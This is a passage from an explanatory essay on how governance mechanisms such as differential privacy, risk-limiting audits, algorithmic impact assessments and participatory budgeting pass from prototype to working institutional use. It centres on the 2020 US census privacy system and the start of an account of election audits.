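# How technical governance mechanisms move from prototype to institutional adoption

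## What counts as a prototype, a pilot and an adoption

A technical governance mechanism is a defined procedure, often mathematical or software-based, that constrains or checks how an institution or a powerful system acts. A simple one is a rule that a village club's bank must refuse any payment above £500 unless two named officers have signed for it. If the treasurer turns up alone with a cheque for £2,000, the bank clerk knows to refuse it. The clerk couldn't decide that from a principle, such as "the club should handle its money honestly", or a policy goal, such as "no losses to fraud this year".

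Researchers and officials have designed such mechanisms for much larger institutions, and four of them have long enough records to trace from first design to daily use. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person, protects the results of the 2020 US census. Risk-limiting audits check randomly chosen ballots by hand and have a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong election outcome. They became law in several US states after years of local trials. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of an automated decision system's likely effects, before they use the system. Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, began in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 1989. *Incorporating Time into Policy Transfer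 Studies* (Morais de Sa e Silva and Porto de Oliveira, 2023) reports about 11,000 cases worldwide.

AI companies' safety policies and outside testing of AI models now raise the questions of how institutions come to use a design and whether it still works as intended once they do. These questions are hard to answer while "adopted" can mean anything from a demonstration to a statute.

### Six stages and the evidence for each

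| Stage | What exists | Evidence that a mechanism has got there |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The mechanism works on paper, in code or in a demonstration, and no institution depends on it | A published design, or code that outsiders can run |
| Pilot | A real institution tries it for a limited time or on a limited scope, and the result binds no one | A named institution, real cases, start and end dates, an account of what went wrong |
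| Mandate | A law, regulation or internal directive requires it | The text of the rule, the date it takes force, the people who must comply |
| Routine use | Staff run it as ordinary work | Repeated cycles, a budget, people whose job it is, a record of results |
| Spread | Other institutions take it up | Dated adoptions, and signs that later adopters were responding to earlier ones |
| Survival or removal | It outlasts the people who introduced it, or someone repeals, suspends or quietly drops it | Use under a new leadership, or a repeal or a last recorded cycle |

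Mechanisms do not always go through the prototype, pilot and adoption stages in order. A legislature can mandate a mechanism that no one has piloted, and an office can routinely use a procedure that no rule requires.

Adoption is also hard to date. Godwin (2015) points out in *Policy Entrepreneurs in Motion*, a conference paper on participatory budgeting in the United States, that event history analysis, the usual statistical method for studying diffusion, has to place each adoption in a single year. A budgeting programme has a planning period, then a first cycle that can take a year, and is developed enough for others to copy only after that. Any of these stages could mark the year of adoption. The method also assumes that every adopter takes up the same form of the innovation, which is a large assumption when one city hands over a ward's budget and another only holds consultations.

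People most often forget the last row of the table, removal, but it deserves the same attention as adoption. Morais de Sa e Silva and Porto de Oliveira found places adopting and abandoning participatory budgeting all the time, an "ebb and flow" that keeps the number of working programmes unstable. The textbook S-curve of diffusion, with a few early adopters, a steep middle and a plateau, can't show this because it plots cumulative adoptions, which never fall. Gilardi (2016), in a review of diffusion research, notes that scholars can study policy abandonment from the same perspective as adoption.

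### Working adoption and nominal adoption

Suppose the club's second officer gets tired of driving over every time a bill comes in, so in January she signs a whole book of blank cheques and leaves it with the treasurer. The constitution still requires two signatures and every cheque the bank receives still has them, but the treasurer can now spend the club's money without anyone else's approval. This is nominal adoption, in which an institution uses the name or paperwork of a mechanism without the part that could change a decision. In a working adoption, staff routinely use that part.

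*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why this happens so easily. It separates an organisation's formal structure (its chart of offices, its programmes and written policies) from what its staff do each day. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations build formal structure because laws, professions and public opinion treat certain structures as proper, and an organisation without them looks negligent. The prevailing theory was that organisations build it to coordinate complicated work. No Smoking signs protect a firm from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. Econometric analyses help to justify a plan to investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and if the plan fails, managers can use them to show that they were prudent.

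An organisation in this position may display a structure that fits its work badly, and close inspection would put the misfit on record. If it refused the structure, or admitted openly that the structure was for show, it would lose the legitimacy and funds that come with it. According to Meyer and Rowan, many organisations instead decouple, which means they keep the structure, let the work proceed separately, and avoid looking too closely at the gap. They make goals vague and let data on results disappear from view. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore cure rates.

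Meyer and Rowan argue that inspection itself becomes ceremonial, which applies directly to governance mechanisms because most of them are forms of inspection. They don't expect outsiders to help much, since accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments also tend to accept credentials at face value. Maintaining a stable relationship is easier than carrying out a real check. Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling to be worst where outputs are hard to appraise. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate. It may be harder still to show that an oversight process has produced a defective approval.

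The article is theoretical. It offers propositions for others to test, and its examples are illustrations rather than data. It also does not call decoupling harmful, since people whom an institution trusts to act in good faith may, over the long run, do better work than people under tight control. That is a fair point about teachers, but it carries less weight for a mechanism meant to stop a powerful institution from doing something, because decoupling leaves the institution free to do it.

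A simple test separates the two kinds of adoption: can the mechanism still change a decision, and has it ever done so?

The first half is about powers. Someone has to receive the result before the decision becomes final, and the rule has to set out what follows from a bad result and who may override it. A mechanism that doesn't meet these requirements is nominal, even if it has a distinguished history. The second half is about the record of what the mechanism has changed, such as a refused payment, a corrected count, or a system that a department redesigned or dropped.

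A mechanism that has never visibly changed a decision may still be working. If a club's treasurer has never tried to pay a large bill alone, the rule against it may be having no effect or may be working very well. Some mechanisms should also change outcomes only rarely. If one election in a thousand names the wrong winner, a hundred audits have less than one chance in ten of including any wrong result (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), so a hundred audits that overturn nothing are no evidence of failure. Evidence of whether the mechanism works then has to come from elsewhere, such as a trial with a planted error, or earlier drafts that people changed because they knew the check was coming.

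### Four routes by which mechanisms spread

Whether an adoption works may depend partly on why the institution adopted. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguish four ways policies spread from one government to another. In learning, officials adopt a policy that seems to have succeeded elsewhere. In competition, they act on what they could gain or lose economically relative to their neighbours. In imitation, they copy a government they want to resemble, without much thought for the consequences. In coercion, an outside power, usually a higher level of government, compels them to adopt the policy. Shipan and Volden illustrate learning with a child who avoids a stove after seeing someone burnt by it, and imitation with a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

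They tested the four on antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. The rules covered government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes. For each year, a statistical model estimated the odds that a city without a given rule would pass one. Each route had its own measure:

- for learning, the share of the state's population that other cities' rules already covered;
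- for competition, the population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own;
- for imitation, whether the nearest larger city had the rule;
- for compulsion, whether the state had its own law, and whether that law barred cities from acting.

When imitation was the only route in the model, a city whose nearest larger neighbour had a rule was three times as likely to pass its own. With the other routes included, the coefficient on imitation fell to 0.456, which multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.6 (*e* raised to the coefficient). Much of what had looked like copying was learning. The effect of learning shrank less when the other routes were added. Ten percentage points more of the state's population under a rule went with 49% higher odds of adoption when learning was the only route in the model, and about 38% higher odds with all four. The effect of imitation also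 faded faster with time. When Shipan and Volden replaced current conditions with those of two years earlier, the coefficient on imitation fell further, by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

For their learning result, Shipan and Volden measured city councils' opportunity to learn and had no direct measure of what any council learned. They defend this by arguing that antismoking laws turned out to work and that cities seldom repealed them. For a mechanism whose effects nobody has established, the same pattern would be much weaker evidence that officials had looked at results.

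The figures for compulsion also need careful interpretation, because the compulsion they measure blocked adoption, often at the urging of the tobacco industry. A state law lowered the odds of a local rule by 26%, and a state law that barred local action lowered them by 94%. Compulsion can also promote adoption, as when the threat of losing federal highway money led American states to raise their drinking ages. Across borders, according to the review *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), theorists of coercion point to powerful states and international lenders that threaten sanctions or promise aid.

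Organisations outside government converge in similar ways. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field look so alike, and named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others under uncertainty. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Normative pressure has no separate place among the four routes, but it matters for technical mechanisms because statisticians, auditors and security engineers carry methods from one employer to the next. In DiMaggio and Powell's account, rational people paradoxically make their organisations increasingly similar while trying to change them.

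Learners may plausibly end up with working adoptions and imitators with nominal ones, since an institution that adopts for appearance's sake has what it wanted once the appearance is in place. But there is little evidence for this. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of the research that grew out of these two classic articles, found that few studies had examined how growing alike and decoupling relate.

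### Early and late adopters: civil service reform

The reason for adopting a practice can also change as it spreads. The classic evidence is Tolbert and Zucker's 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935. Before reform, cities ran on patronage, in which the winning party filled city jobs with its supporters. Civil service rules replaced this with hiring by examination and protection from dismissal on political grounds.

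Where a state required civil service reform, as New York and Massachusetts did early on, cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread slowly. Tolbert and Zucker found that until around 1915, a city's characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt the reform. Early adopters tended to be larger, with a bigger middle class, and seem to have faced particular administrative problems. Later, those characteristics predicted little, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that civil service had become what a proper city was expected to have.

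The first half of that finding is stronger than the second. Convention is only one possible explanation for adoption once local needs no longer explain it. City employees, for example, had good reason to campaign for protected jobs. The date of an adoption also doesn't show whether it was nominal. A city that adopted in 1930 because other cities had done so could still have examinations that stopped the mayor from giving jobs to relatives.

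### What the well-known cases leave out

Civil service reform also shows how famous examples can mislead. *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform* used data on all municipal employees from 1850 to 1940 to test whether the reforms reduced immigrants' share of city jobs. It found no evidence that the share held by foreign-born whites fell. Irish immigrants in particular gained, mostly in blue-collar work in small and medium-sized municipalities. Accounts that generalised from the largest cities had missed these gains.

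People write about differential privacy, risk-limiting audits, algorithmic impact assessments and participatory budgeting because institutions adopted them. Godwin observes that most studies of diffusion look back on innovations that have already spread. Event history analysis starts measuring time at the first adoption, so it too leaves out prototypes that nobody adopted.

Studying only the prototypes that were adopted can be very misleading. Suppose there are 100 prototypes, 50 of which have an energetic champion inside a government agency. Institutions adopt five, all of which have a champion. Anyone who studies only those five will correctly report that every success had a champion, and may advise inventors that a champion is the key. But the other 45 prototypes with champions were not adopted. Having a champion raised the chance of adoption from zero to one in ten, and nobody could calculate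 the one-in-ten figure from the five successes alone.

Comparisons within each case partly correct for this by including states that ran a pilot and stopped, cities that dropped their programme, and agencies that could have used the same mechanism but declined it. These comparisons can help show what blocked or reversed an adoption, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a new prototype is to be adopted, because none of them include the designs that no institution ever tried.

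## Tying the mechanism to an existing duty: differential privacy at the US Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau must publish detailed population counts and keep each person's answers confidential, two duties that conflict. Governments use the counts to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, draw voting districts and allocate at least $675 billion of federal money a year. A 1929 law barred the Bureau from publishing anything "whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual can be identified", and in 1954 Congress included the rule in Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census.

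Bureau staff swear a lifetime oath to uphold that duty. According to boyd and Sarathy (2026), in *Differential Perspectives*, the oath affects everything the agency does. Their essay, first published in 2022, draws on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews. One of the two also contributes to an open-source differential privacy project, a possible source of bias in their account of the method's critics. The agency also had a history of breaches. During the Second World War, after Congress had suspended the legal protection, officials used census data to help intern Americans of Japanese ancestry. After the 2000 census, the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security special tabulations of Arab Americans.

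The people who wanted the Bureau to adopt differential privacy had to show that its existing methods no longer provided confidentiality, but they never had to persuade it that confidentiality mattered.

### The definition and its first use

In 2003 computer scientists proved that anyone with enough statistics about a database can rebuild the database itself. Three years later, four cryptographers proposed differential privacy as a remedy. Their definition compares two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except for one person's record. A procedure M that involves some randomness satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E,

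P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E).

Changing one person's record can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely. An outsider who sees the result therefore learns little that depends on whether that person answered.

Suppose 30 people live in a census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures. Adding or removing one person changes the count by 1. The Bureau could protect the count by adding Laplace noise, a random number z drawn with probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|). The chance of publishing a value near v is then proportional to e^(−ε|v − 30|) if the true count is 30, and to e^(−ε|v − 31|) if it is 31. The two exponents never differ by more than ε, so the two chances never differ by more than a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has variance 2/ε² and standard deviation √2/ε.

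| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Range that contains the noise 95% of the time | Highest level to which the count can raise an outsider's 50% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 people | ±30 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.4 people | ±3 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.35 people | ±0.75 | 98% |

For a block of 30 people, an ε of 0.1 makes the count almost useless and an ε of 4 makes it almost exact. Epsilon adds up across counts that include the same person, so if the Bureau publishes 40 such counts at 0.1 each, the total is 4. An agency therefore sets a total, the privacy-loss budget, and divides it among everything it publishes. It can make its exact method public because only the random numbers need to stay secret.

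The Bureau began experimenting with differential privacy within about a year of its invention. In 2008 it released OnTheMap, an online tool for mapping data that link workers to their employers. John Abowd, a Cornell economist then on a fellowship at the Bureau, led the confidentiality work. OnTheMap was an easy place to start because the method let the Bureau release data it had never published before, so users had no older version to compare it with. It was poor preparation for the census for the same reason, since census users already had tables they relied on.

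### The Bureau attacks its own tables

Census Bureau leaders worried that the data published from the 2010 census might be vulnerable, but they had too little time to change their method. They again relied mainly on swapping, in which the Bureau exchanges the location of a household that stands out in its area with that of another household before making the tables. Executives then recruited Abowd as chief scientist and had him lead a team to find out whether an outsider could undo the protection.

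*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the attack. The first of its two stages rebuilds individual records from tables. Every published count is a sum over people, so the tables form a huge system of equations, and optimisation software can look for a set of people that satisfies them all. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, anyone can do this by hand. One table shows a single resident, who is white, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from 2010 and reconstructed block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for all 308,745,538 people. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables when age is grouped into bands, and an outsider can confirm this without confidential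 data.

In the second stage, the attacker takes a file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, links each person to a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and reads the person's race and ethnicity from that record. The team tried this with commercial data the Bureau had bought between 2009 and 2011, and then with the same details from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information. They checked the results against the real census records.

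| | Commercial data | Census-quality data |
|---|---|---|
| People in the attacker's file | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Linked to a reconstructed record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Links confirmed as correct | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Share of links correct | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Share correct if the attacker guesses the block's commonest race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% |

These figures refine earlier ones that Abowd gave in court in 2021. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (Hullman, 2021) reported that the worst case at that time was about 180 million confirmed matches, or 58% of the population, and that Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

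The attack mattered especially inside the Bureau because it showed that the agency had, in effect, published a file that its own rules prohibited. Before 2010, the Bureau had decided that swapping alone was too weak to protect individual records. It would release only a 10% sample of them, with further alterations, and would identify no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It didn't apply these limits to tables made from the same records, because staff assumed that adding people together was protection enough. The attack turned the tables back into records for the whole population, each placed in its census block.

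In 2017 the agency decided that its earlier methods would not protect the 2020 census, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022). Abowd had led the first use of differential privacy, ran the test that discredited its predecessor, and later defended both in court. An advocate with that many roles can move a large agency quickly, but it also meant that outsiders who doubted the test were doubting the same official who proposed the remedy.

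### How much of the match was guessing?

The critics' best evidence is in the last row of the table. With commercial data, an attacker who ignored the reconstruction and assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would have been right more often than the Bureau's attack was.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, raised the problem by generating random people from national statistics and comparing their matches with the Bureau's. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* used the majority guess and argued that this guess is not an attack, since the Bureau publishes block tables partly so that people can learn a block's majority race. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically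 infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each pairs names with records differently. Critics also pointed out that nobody had documented a case of anyone identifying a person from the published census tables.

Muralidhar's objection is the easiest to test, and it fails for much of the country. Abowd and colleagues calculated how much any two reconstructions could differ. With age again grouped in bands, 70% of blocks have only one possible reconstruction, and any two reconstructions of the whole country can differ in at most 20.1% of records.

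The guessing objection holds for the headline figures. Abowd and colleagues concede that the overall rates are similar, but reply that the overall rate is the wrong measure. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as white in 2020, so an outsider can guess that a resident is white whether or not she filled in her form, and without her answers having leaked. The better test is whether an outsider can learn something that depends on her own record being in the tables.

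The test should therefore focus on people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, since a majority guess will be wrong about them. The team identified 3.4 million such people who were also each the only person of their sex and age band in a block with a single reconstruction. With census-quality data, the attack linked 2.4 million of them and was correct for 95.2% of those, compared with 2.5% for the majority guess and 20.2% for guessing in proportion to the block's racial mix. With commercial data, the attack linked far fewer people, about 587,000, but was correct for 95.4% of them.

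This is strong evidence of a leak, though a much narrower one than "58% of the population" suggests. In *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, Ruggles said Hullman's main substantive argument was a related point, that reconstruction beats chance in blocks with fewer than ten residents. The attacker in these experiments also learns only race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues argue that a larger attack could show whether a couple was in a same-sex marriage or a child was adopted, but they did not run one. Their paper with the full comparison came out more than two years after the Bureau had used the new method on the 2020 data. An agency that tests its own defences could avoid a long argument by working out at the start how well an attacker would do by guessing.

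### How the TopDown algorithm works

Adding noise to each block's count would satisfy the definition of differential privacy, but summing those counts would produce poor totals for larger areas because the errors accumulate. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 5,892,698 blocks. If the noise in each block has a variance of 1, the national total has a variance of 5,892,698, or a standard deviation of about 2,400 people. If the Bureau instead divides the same privacy budget equally among six levels of geography, from block to nation, and measures each level separately, every count has a variance of 6. This makes block counts somewhat less accurate but greatly improves the counts for much larger areas.

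TopDown builds on that idea. For the redistricting file, the first detailed product of the 2020 census, it works as follows.

1. The Bureau sorts people into 2,016 categories: eight types of living quarters, two age groups (under 18, and 18 or over), two ethnicities and 63 combinations of races. It makes a table of these for the nation and for every state, county, tract, block group and block.
2. It adds random noise to counts from each table. Some are totals and others are as detailed as the 2,016 categories. The noise follows a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers, which produces fewer extreme errors than Laplace noise.
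3. Starting with the nation, the algorithm finds the set of non-negative numbers that best fits all the noisy counts, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It then rounds them to whole people.
4. It fixes the national table and estimates the states in the same way, with the added condition that they sum to the nation. It then does the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks.
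5. It writes out one record for each person in the finished tables, and the Bureau's ordinary software counts these records to produce the published figures.

The Bureau publishes a few figures without adding noise. It reports state populations exactly as counted because they determine how many House seats each state gets. It also publishes exact counts of the housing units in each block and of each type of occupied institution, such as prisons and dormitories. The privacy guarantee does not cover these figures.

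The noise is unbiased because it is as likely to raise a count as to lower it. The bias comes from steps 3 and 4. Suppose a block has no residents of a certain race and age. The noise might make the count 3 or −3, and over many such blocks the errors cancel out. But a block can't have −3 people. If the algorithm raises every negative count to zero and leaves positive counts unchanged, empty categories gain people on average.

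Under the final settings, the noise on each detailed count in a block had a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the algorithm simply replaced negative counts with zero, an empty category would gain about 1.3 people on average. A block of ordinary homes has 252 possible categories of age, ethnicity and race, most of them empty, so these gains would add roughly 300 people to a block, while the average inhabited block has about 50.

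Consistency prevents that inflation, because the blocks must sum to the block group above them. But it also means that people added in one place have to come from another. When the Bureau ran the final system on 2010 data, blocks that had homes but no residents gained 2.7 people on average. Half of the blocks with 1,000 or more people lost at least 26. Diverse areas also lost people, since their residents are spread over more categories. Counts were 2.9 people too low on average in the most diverse fifth of block groups and about 1.6 too high in the least diverse two-fifths. The team reduced such errors in tracts and counties by setting an area's total population first and filling in the details afterwards.

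Most of this trouble came from an early decision about file formats. The Bureau's tabulation software required a list of whole people, and the agency had neither the time nor the money to rewrite every system that used the output. Officials also expected fractional or negative counts of people to upset lawyers and judges. The designers did not expect the requirement to cause serious technical problems, but by 2020 and 2021, according to boyd and Sarathy, they were spending almost all their technical effort on reducing its harm.

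### Users who had taken the census as exact

In July 2018 the Bureau published a notice asking people which census data they used and at what level of geography. *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* (Bouk and boyd) points out that the notice did not tell people their answers would help redesign how the Bureau produced the data. Abowd announced the change on a government blog a month later. By December, a task force led by Steven Ruggles, who studies historical populations at the University of Minnesota, had issued a report on the plan, *Implications of Differential Privacy for Census Bureau Data and Scientific Research* (Ruggles 2018).

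The Bureau asked data users which statistics most needed to be accurate. They answered that they needed all of them, and hundreds signed a letter of protest. Many were appalled that the Bureau intended to alter the data.

The Census Bureau had been altering its published figures since 1990. In earlier censuses it had protected people by leaving out some tables, but that was no longer enough once it came under pressure to publish block-level figures for the whole country. It began swapping households, and erasing some answers and filling them in from neighbours. It kept the details secret because anyone who knew them could undo some of the protection. As a result, users could not tell how inaccurate the figures were, and most had no reason to ask. From hints in a technical presentation, boyd and Sarathy infer that the Bureau swapped 2% to 4% of households nationally in 2010.

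Bureau scientists saw differential privacy as a better version of what they already did. They offered users the source code, but most users wanted to see what would happen to familiar tables. In October 2019 the Bureau released the first demonstration files, which it made by running the confidential 2010 census records through the new system. Outsiders could compare these files only with the published 2010 tables, which contained errors from swapping, the older method. Any difference they found mixed the errors of the two systems, and only the Bureau could separate them.

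At a workshop that December, users reported poor figures for small areas and small groups, and bias from the step that removed negative numbers. The Bureau found the feedback useful and fixed some of the faults, but many participants left angry. Officials then made things worse by explaining that the 2010 tables had never been exact. People who had trusted those tables for years felt that the Bureau was using its own hidden errors to justify new ones.

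The Bureau also failed to win the support of likely allies. Experts in differential privacy asked for the noisy counts from step 2 to judge how much damage the later steps did. Some lawyers feared that a second set of figures, which included negative population counts, would cause chaos in redistricting. Release was also technically difficult because the system used additional detailed counts that the Bureau had never meant to publish. Without the noisy counts, the experts would not endorse the system, and most privacy groups stayed quiet.

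### Who chose epsilon

Title 13 requires confidentiality but doesn't set a value for ε, the privacy-loss budget. The law could justify an ε of 1 or of 10, and engineers had no technical reason to prefer either. The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, made the choice. It generally asked for the smallest budget that would meet a set level of accuracy, so in practice the accuracy targets determined ε.

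The main accuracy target came from redistricting. In places with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's published share of the population had to be within five percentage points of its counted share at least 95% of the time. From December 2020 to April 2021, staff searched for the smallest privacy-loss budget that would meet this target, one level of geography at a time.

By then the Bureau was measuring the budget with another number, ρ (rho), which suits bell-shaped noise and also adds up across counts. Each ρ converts to different values of ε depending on the accepted chance of exceeding ε, which the Bureau set at one in ten billion. Its published figures for the last demonstration files fit the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln 10¹⁰), which also gives the ε for the final budget below.

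| Version | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | not used | 6 |
| September and November 2020 | 0.1885 | 4.36 |
| April 2021, lower budget | 0.1885 | 4.36 |
| April 2021, higher budget | 1.095 | 11.14 |
| Final redistricting file | 2.63 | about 18.2 |

The 2019 and May 2020 files covered more tables and used a different kind of noise, so those rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. The Bureau announced the final budget as an ε of 19.61 because it added separate figures for people and housing units.

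The higher April budget met the redistricting target. The Bureau then took comments for a month and received 48 detailed ones, along with recommendations from two advisory committees. Many people needed better figures for purposes other than redistricting. The committee that set the budget met for four and a half hours in total between 3 and 8 June 2021 and more than doubled ρ.

The Bureau seemed at first to have kept the name of differential privacy but given up most of its protection. An ε of 18.2 allows one person's record to make a result up to about 80 million times as likely. A paid expert witness against the Bureau told the press that the method's inventors "regard such a high epsilon as pointless".

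Two facts count against that reading. First, the Bureau gave the extra budget to larger areas and cut the amount for blocks. Blocks had about half of the budget for data on people in April, a ρ of roughly 0.53, but only 4% of the larger final budget, or about 0.10. This added noise to the detailed block counts, and that noise does the most to hide where a person lives. Second, Abowd and colleagues applied the final settings for a later, more detailed 2020 file to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. Among the 3.4 million most exposed people, the share of correct links fell from about 95% to 21.8%, close to what proportional guessing achieves. Swapping half of all households lowered it only to 77.9%.

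That is good evidence of protection against this attack, though it comes from a team testing its own system. It is weaker than the guarantee of differential privacy with a small ε, which limits what any attack can reveal, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Redistricting and Alabama's lawsuit

The most damaging criticism came just before the committee met. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny and colleagues (2021) simulated voting districts with the April 2021 demonstration files. They concluded that the noise would prevent states from accurately drawing the equal-population districts that courts require, and that the errors varied with an area's racial and partisan make-up. They also found that they could predict voters' race as well from the protected data as from the published 2010 data, and questioned what the noise was protecting.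 This last criticism repeats the confusion over guessing, since predictions from names and neighbourhoods do not depend on a voter's own census form, but the first two are more serious.

Other researchers replied that the published 2010 tables were not a true standard, because swapping had altered some of their figures. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) answered this objection well for total population in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance*. Swapping had left each block's total unchanged, so the 2010 tables showed the totals the Bureau had counted. The objection has more force for race, which swapping did alter.

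At least one outside test supported the Bureau. In *Census TopDown*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) argued, mainly from reconstructed Texas data, that the new system would not harm redistricting. The Bureau's own results with the final budget were better than its target. They met the five-point standard for towns and similar places with populations as small as 200 to 249, and for all 73 sample districts that the Justice Department had supplied.

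The Bureau also compared the noise with the census's other errors, such as missing people or counting them twice. The noise changed a block's population by 4.8 people on average, and one simulation put the counting error at 5.4. For counties, the figures were 1.75 and 964. These comparisons strongly support the accuracy of counts for larger areas, but they don't settle the complaint about equal districts, because courts treat the published count as the true one and the other errors are already in it. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023), by Kenny and several of the same co-authors, found TopDown about as accurate as swapping, though its errors could still be substantial in places with few people.

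Alabama sued the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent agency, over the dispute in 2021. Both sides brought experts. A group of privacy researchers told the court that reconstruction was a real threat and differential privacy the right response, but they did not defend the Bureau's version of it. The judges ruled for the government on procedural grounds, without deciding the technical questions. The Bureau published the redistricting file on 12 August, and the case was dismissed in September.

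So the Bureau won without a ruling on whether Title 13 required the noise, or even allowed it. The existing duty had been enough to persuade the agency and gave the government a respectable public argument, but whoever next had the power to interpret that duty could still read it differently.

For 2030, the Bureau changed the order of its work, publishing seven principles for comparing methods and revising them after feedback before it chose one. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes these principles. Staff then scored ten candidates, including three kinds of swapping. The same executive committee again chose noise with a formal guarantee for block populations. It left the accuracy targets for later so that users could test demonstration files before anyone settled how much noise to add. The committee's choice stood until a Commerce Department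 order banned added noise.

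## Running pilots until the method fits the work: risk-limiting election audits

The Census Bureau had to change its whole national system for a single census, so many of the faults came out in public, while American election officials could try risk-limiting audits, a new way of checking vote counts, in one county at a time. Three California counties ran the first four in 2008. Colorado ran the first statewide audits in 2017, after seven years of its own pilots.

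Risk-limiting audits test whether a full hand count of the paper ballots would name the same winner as the machines did. Scanners count most American ballots, and they can fail. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, mention a voting system in Humboldt County whose database dropped 197 ballots without warning. A full hand count would catch an error like that, but it takes a lot of work. A risk-limiting audit therefore starts with a random sample and goes on to a full hand count only if the sample leaves too much doubt about the winner.

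### How the audit works

1. Voters mark paper ballots, or check a printed record of their choices, and officials keep the paper under seal.
2. Officials make a ballot manifest, a list of every container and batch with the number of ballots in each. They shouldn't take these numbers from the vote-counting software, because a faulty system could then hide ballots from the audit.
3. They fix the reported results and choose a risk limit.
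4. In a public meeting, people roll a ten-sided die 20 times. The digits form a random seed, which a computer program turns into a list of ballots to fetch, such as the 203rd ballot in batch 14. Nobody can predict the list before the roll, and anyone with the manifest can rerun the program afterwards.
5. A board with members from both parties finds those ballots and reads them by eye.
6. A calculation measures how strongly the sample supports the reported winner. If the evidence meets the risk limit, the audit stops. If it doesn't, officials draw more ballots.
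7. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the winner.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when the reported winner actually lost. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the reported winner won.

Most older audits lacked the last two steps. State laws typically required officials to check a fixed share of precincts or machines and then stop. Statisticians had calculated how many ballots to check for a good chance of finding at least one error. But almost any large check finds an error, because people and scanners sometimes read a smudged mark differently, and officials then had no rule for whether to continue. Hall and colleagues asked instead whether a wrong outcome would probably have produced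 more errors than the auditors found.

Legislators had tried to write statistical requirements into law before. North Carolina required a sample that would "produce a statistically significant result", and New Jersey asked for 99% "statistical power". According to Hall and colleagues, neither wording made sense to a statistician. New Jersey's machines also left no paper trail at the time, so there was nothing to audit.

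### Why the sample can be so small

Officials can check sampled ballots in two main ways. In a comparison audit, they compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of it, called the cast vote record. In a ballot-polling audit, they tally the votes in the sample, much as a pollster would, without using the individual machine records.

Suppose 10,000 people vote in a town, and the machines report 5,050 votes for Ahmed and 4,950 for Brown. Each Brown vote misread as a vote for Ahmed changes the gap by two, so if Ahmed didn't really win, the machines must have misread at least 50 ballots, or one in 200. The chance that *n* random draws miss all the misread ballots is at most (199/200)ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 919 draws. So if the reported result were wrong, there would be less than a 1% chance that 919 random ballots would all match their machine records.

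The formula that auditors use adds a small allowance:

n = 2γ × ln(1/α) ÷ m

Here α is the risk limit, and m is the diluted margin, which is the winner's lead divided by the total number of ballots cast. The constant γ is usually 1.03905. If it were exactly 1, a single ballot on which the machine had given the loser's vote to the winner would force a full hand count. With a 1% margin and a 1% risk limit, n = 2 × 1.03905 × 4.605 ÷ 0.01, or about 957 ballots.

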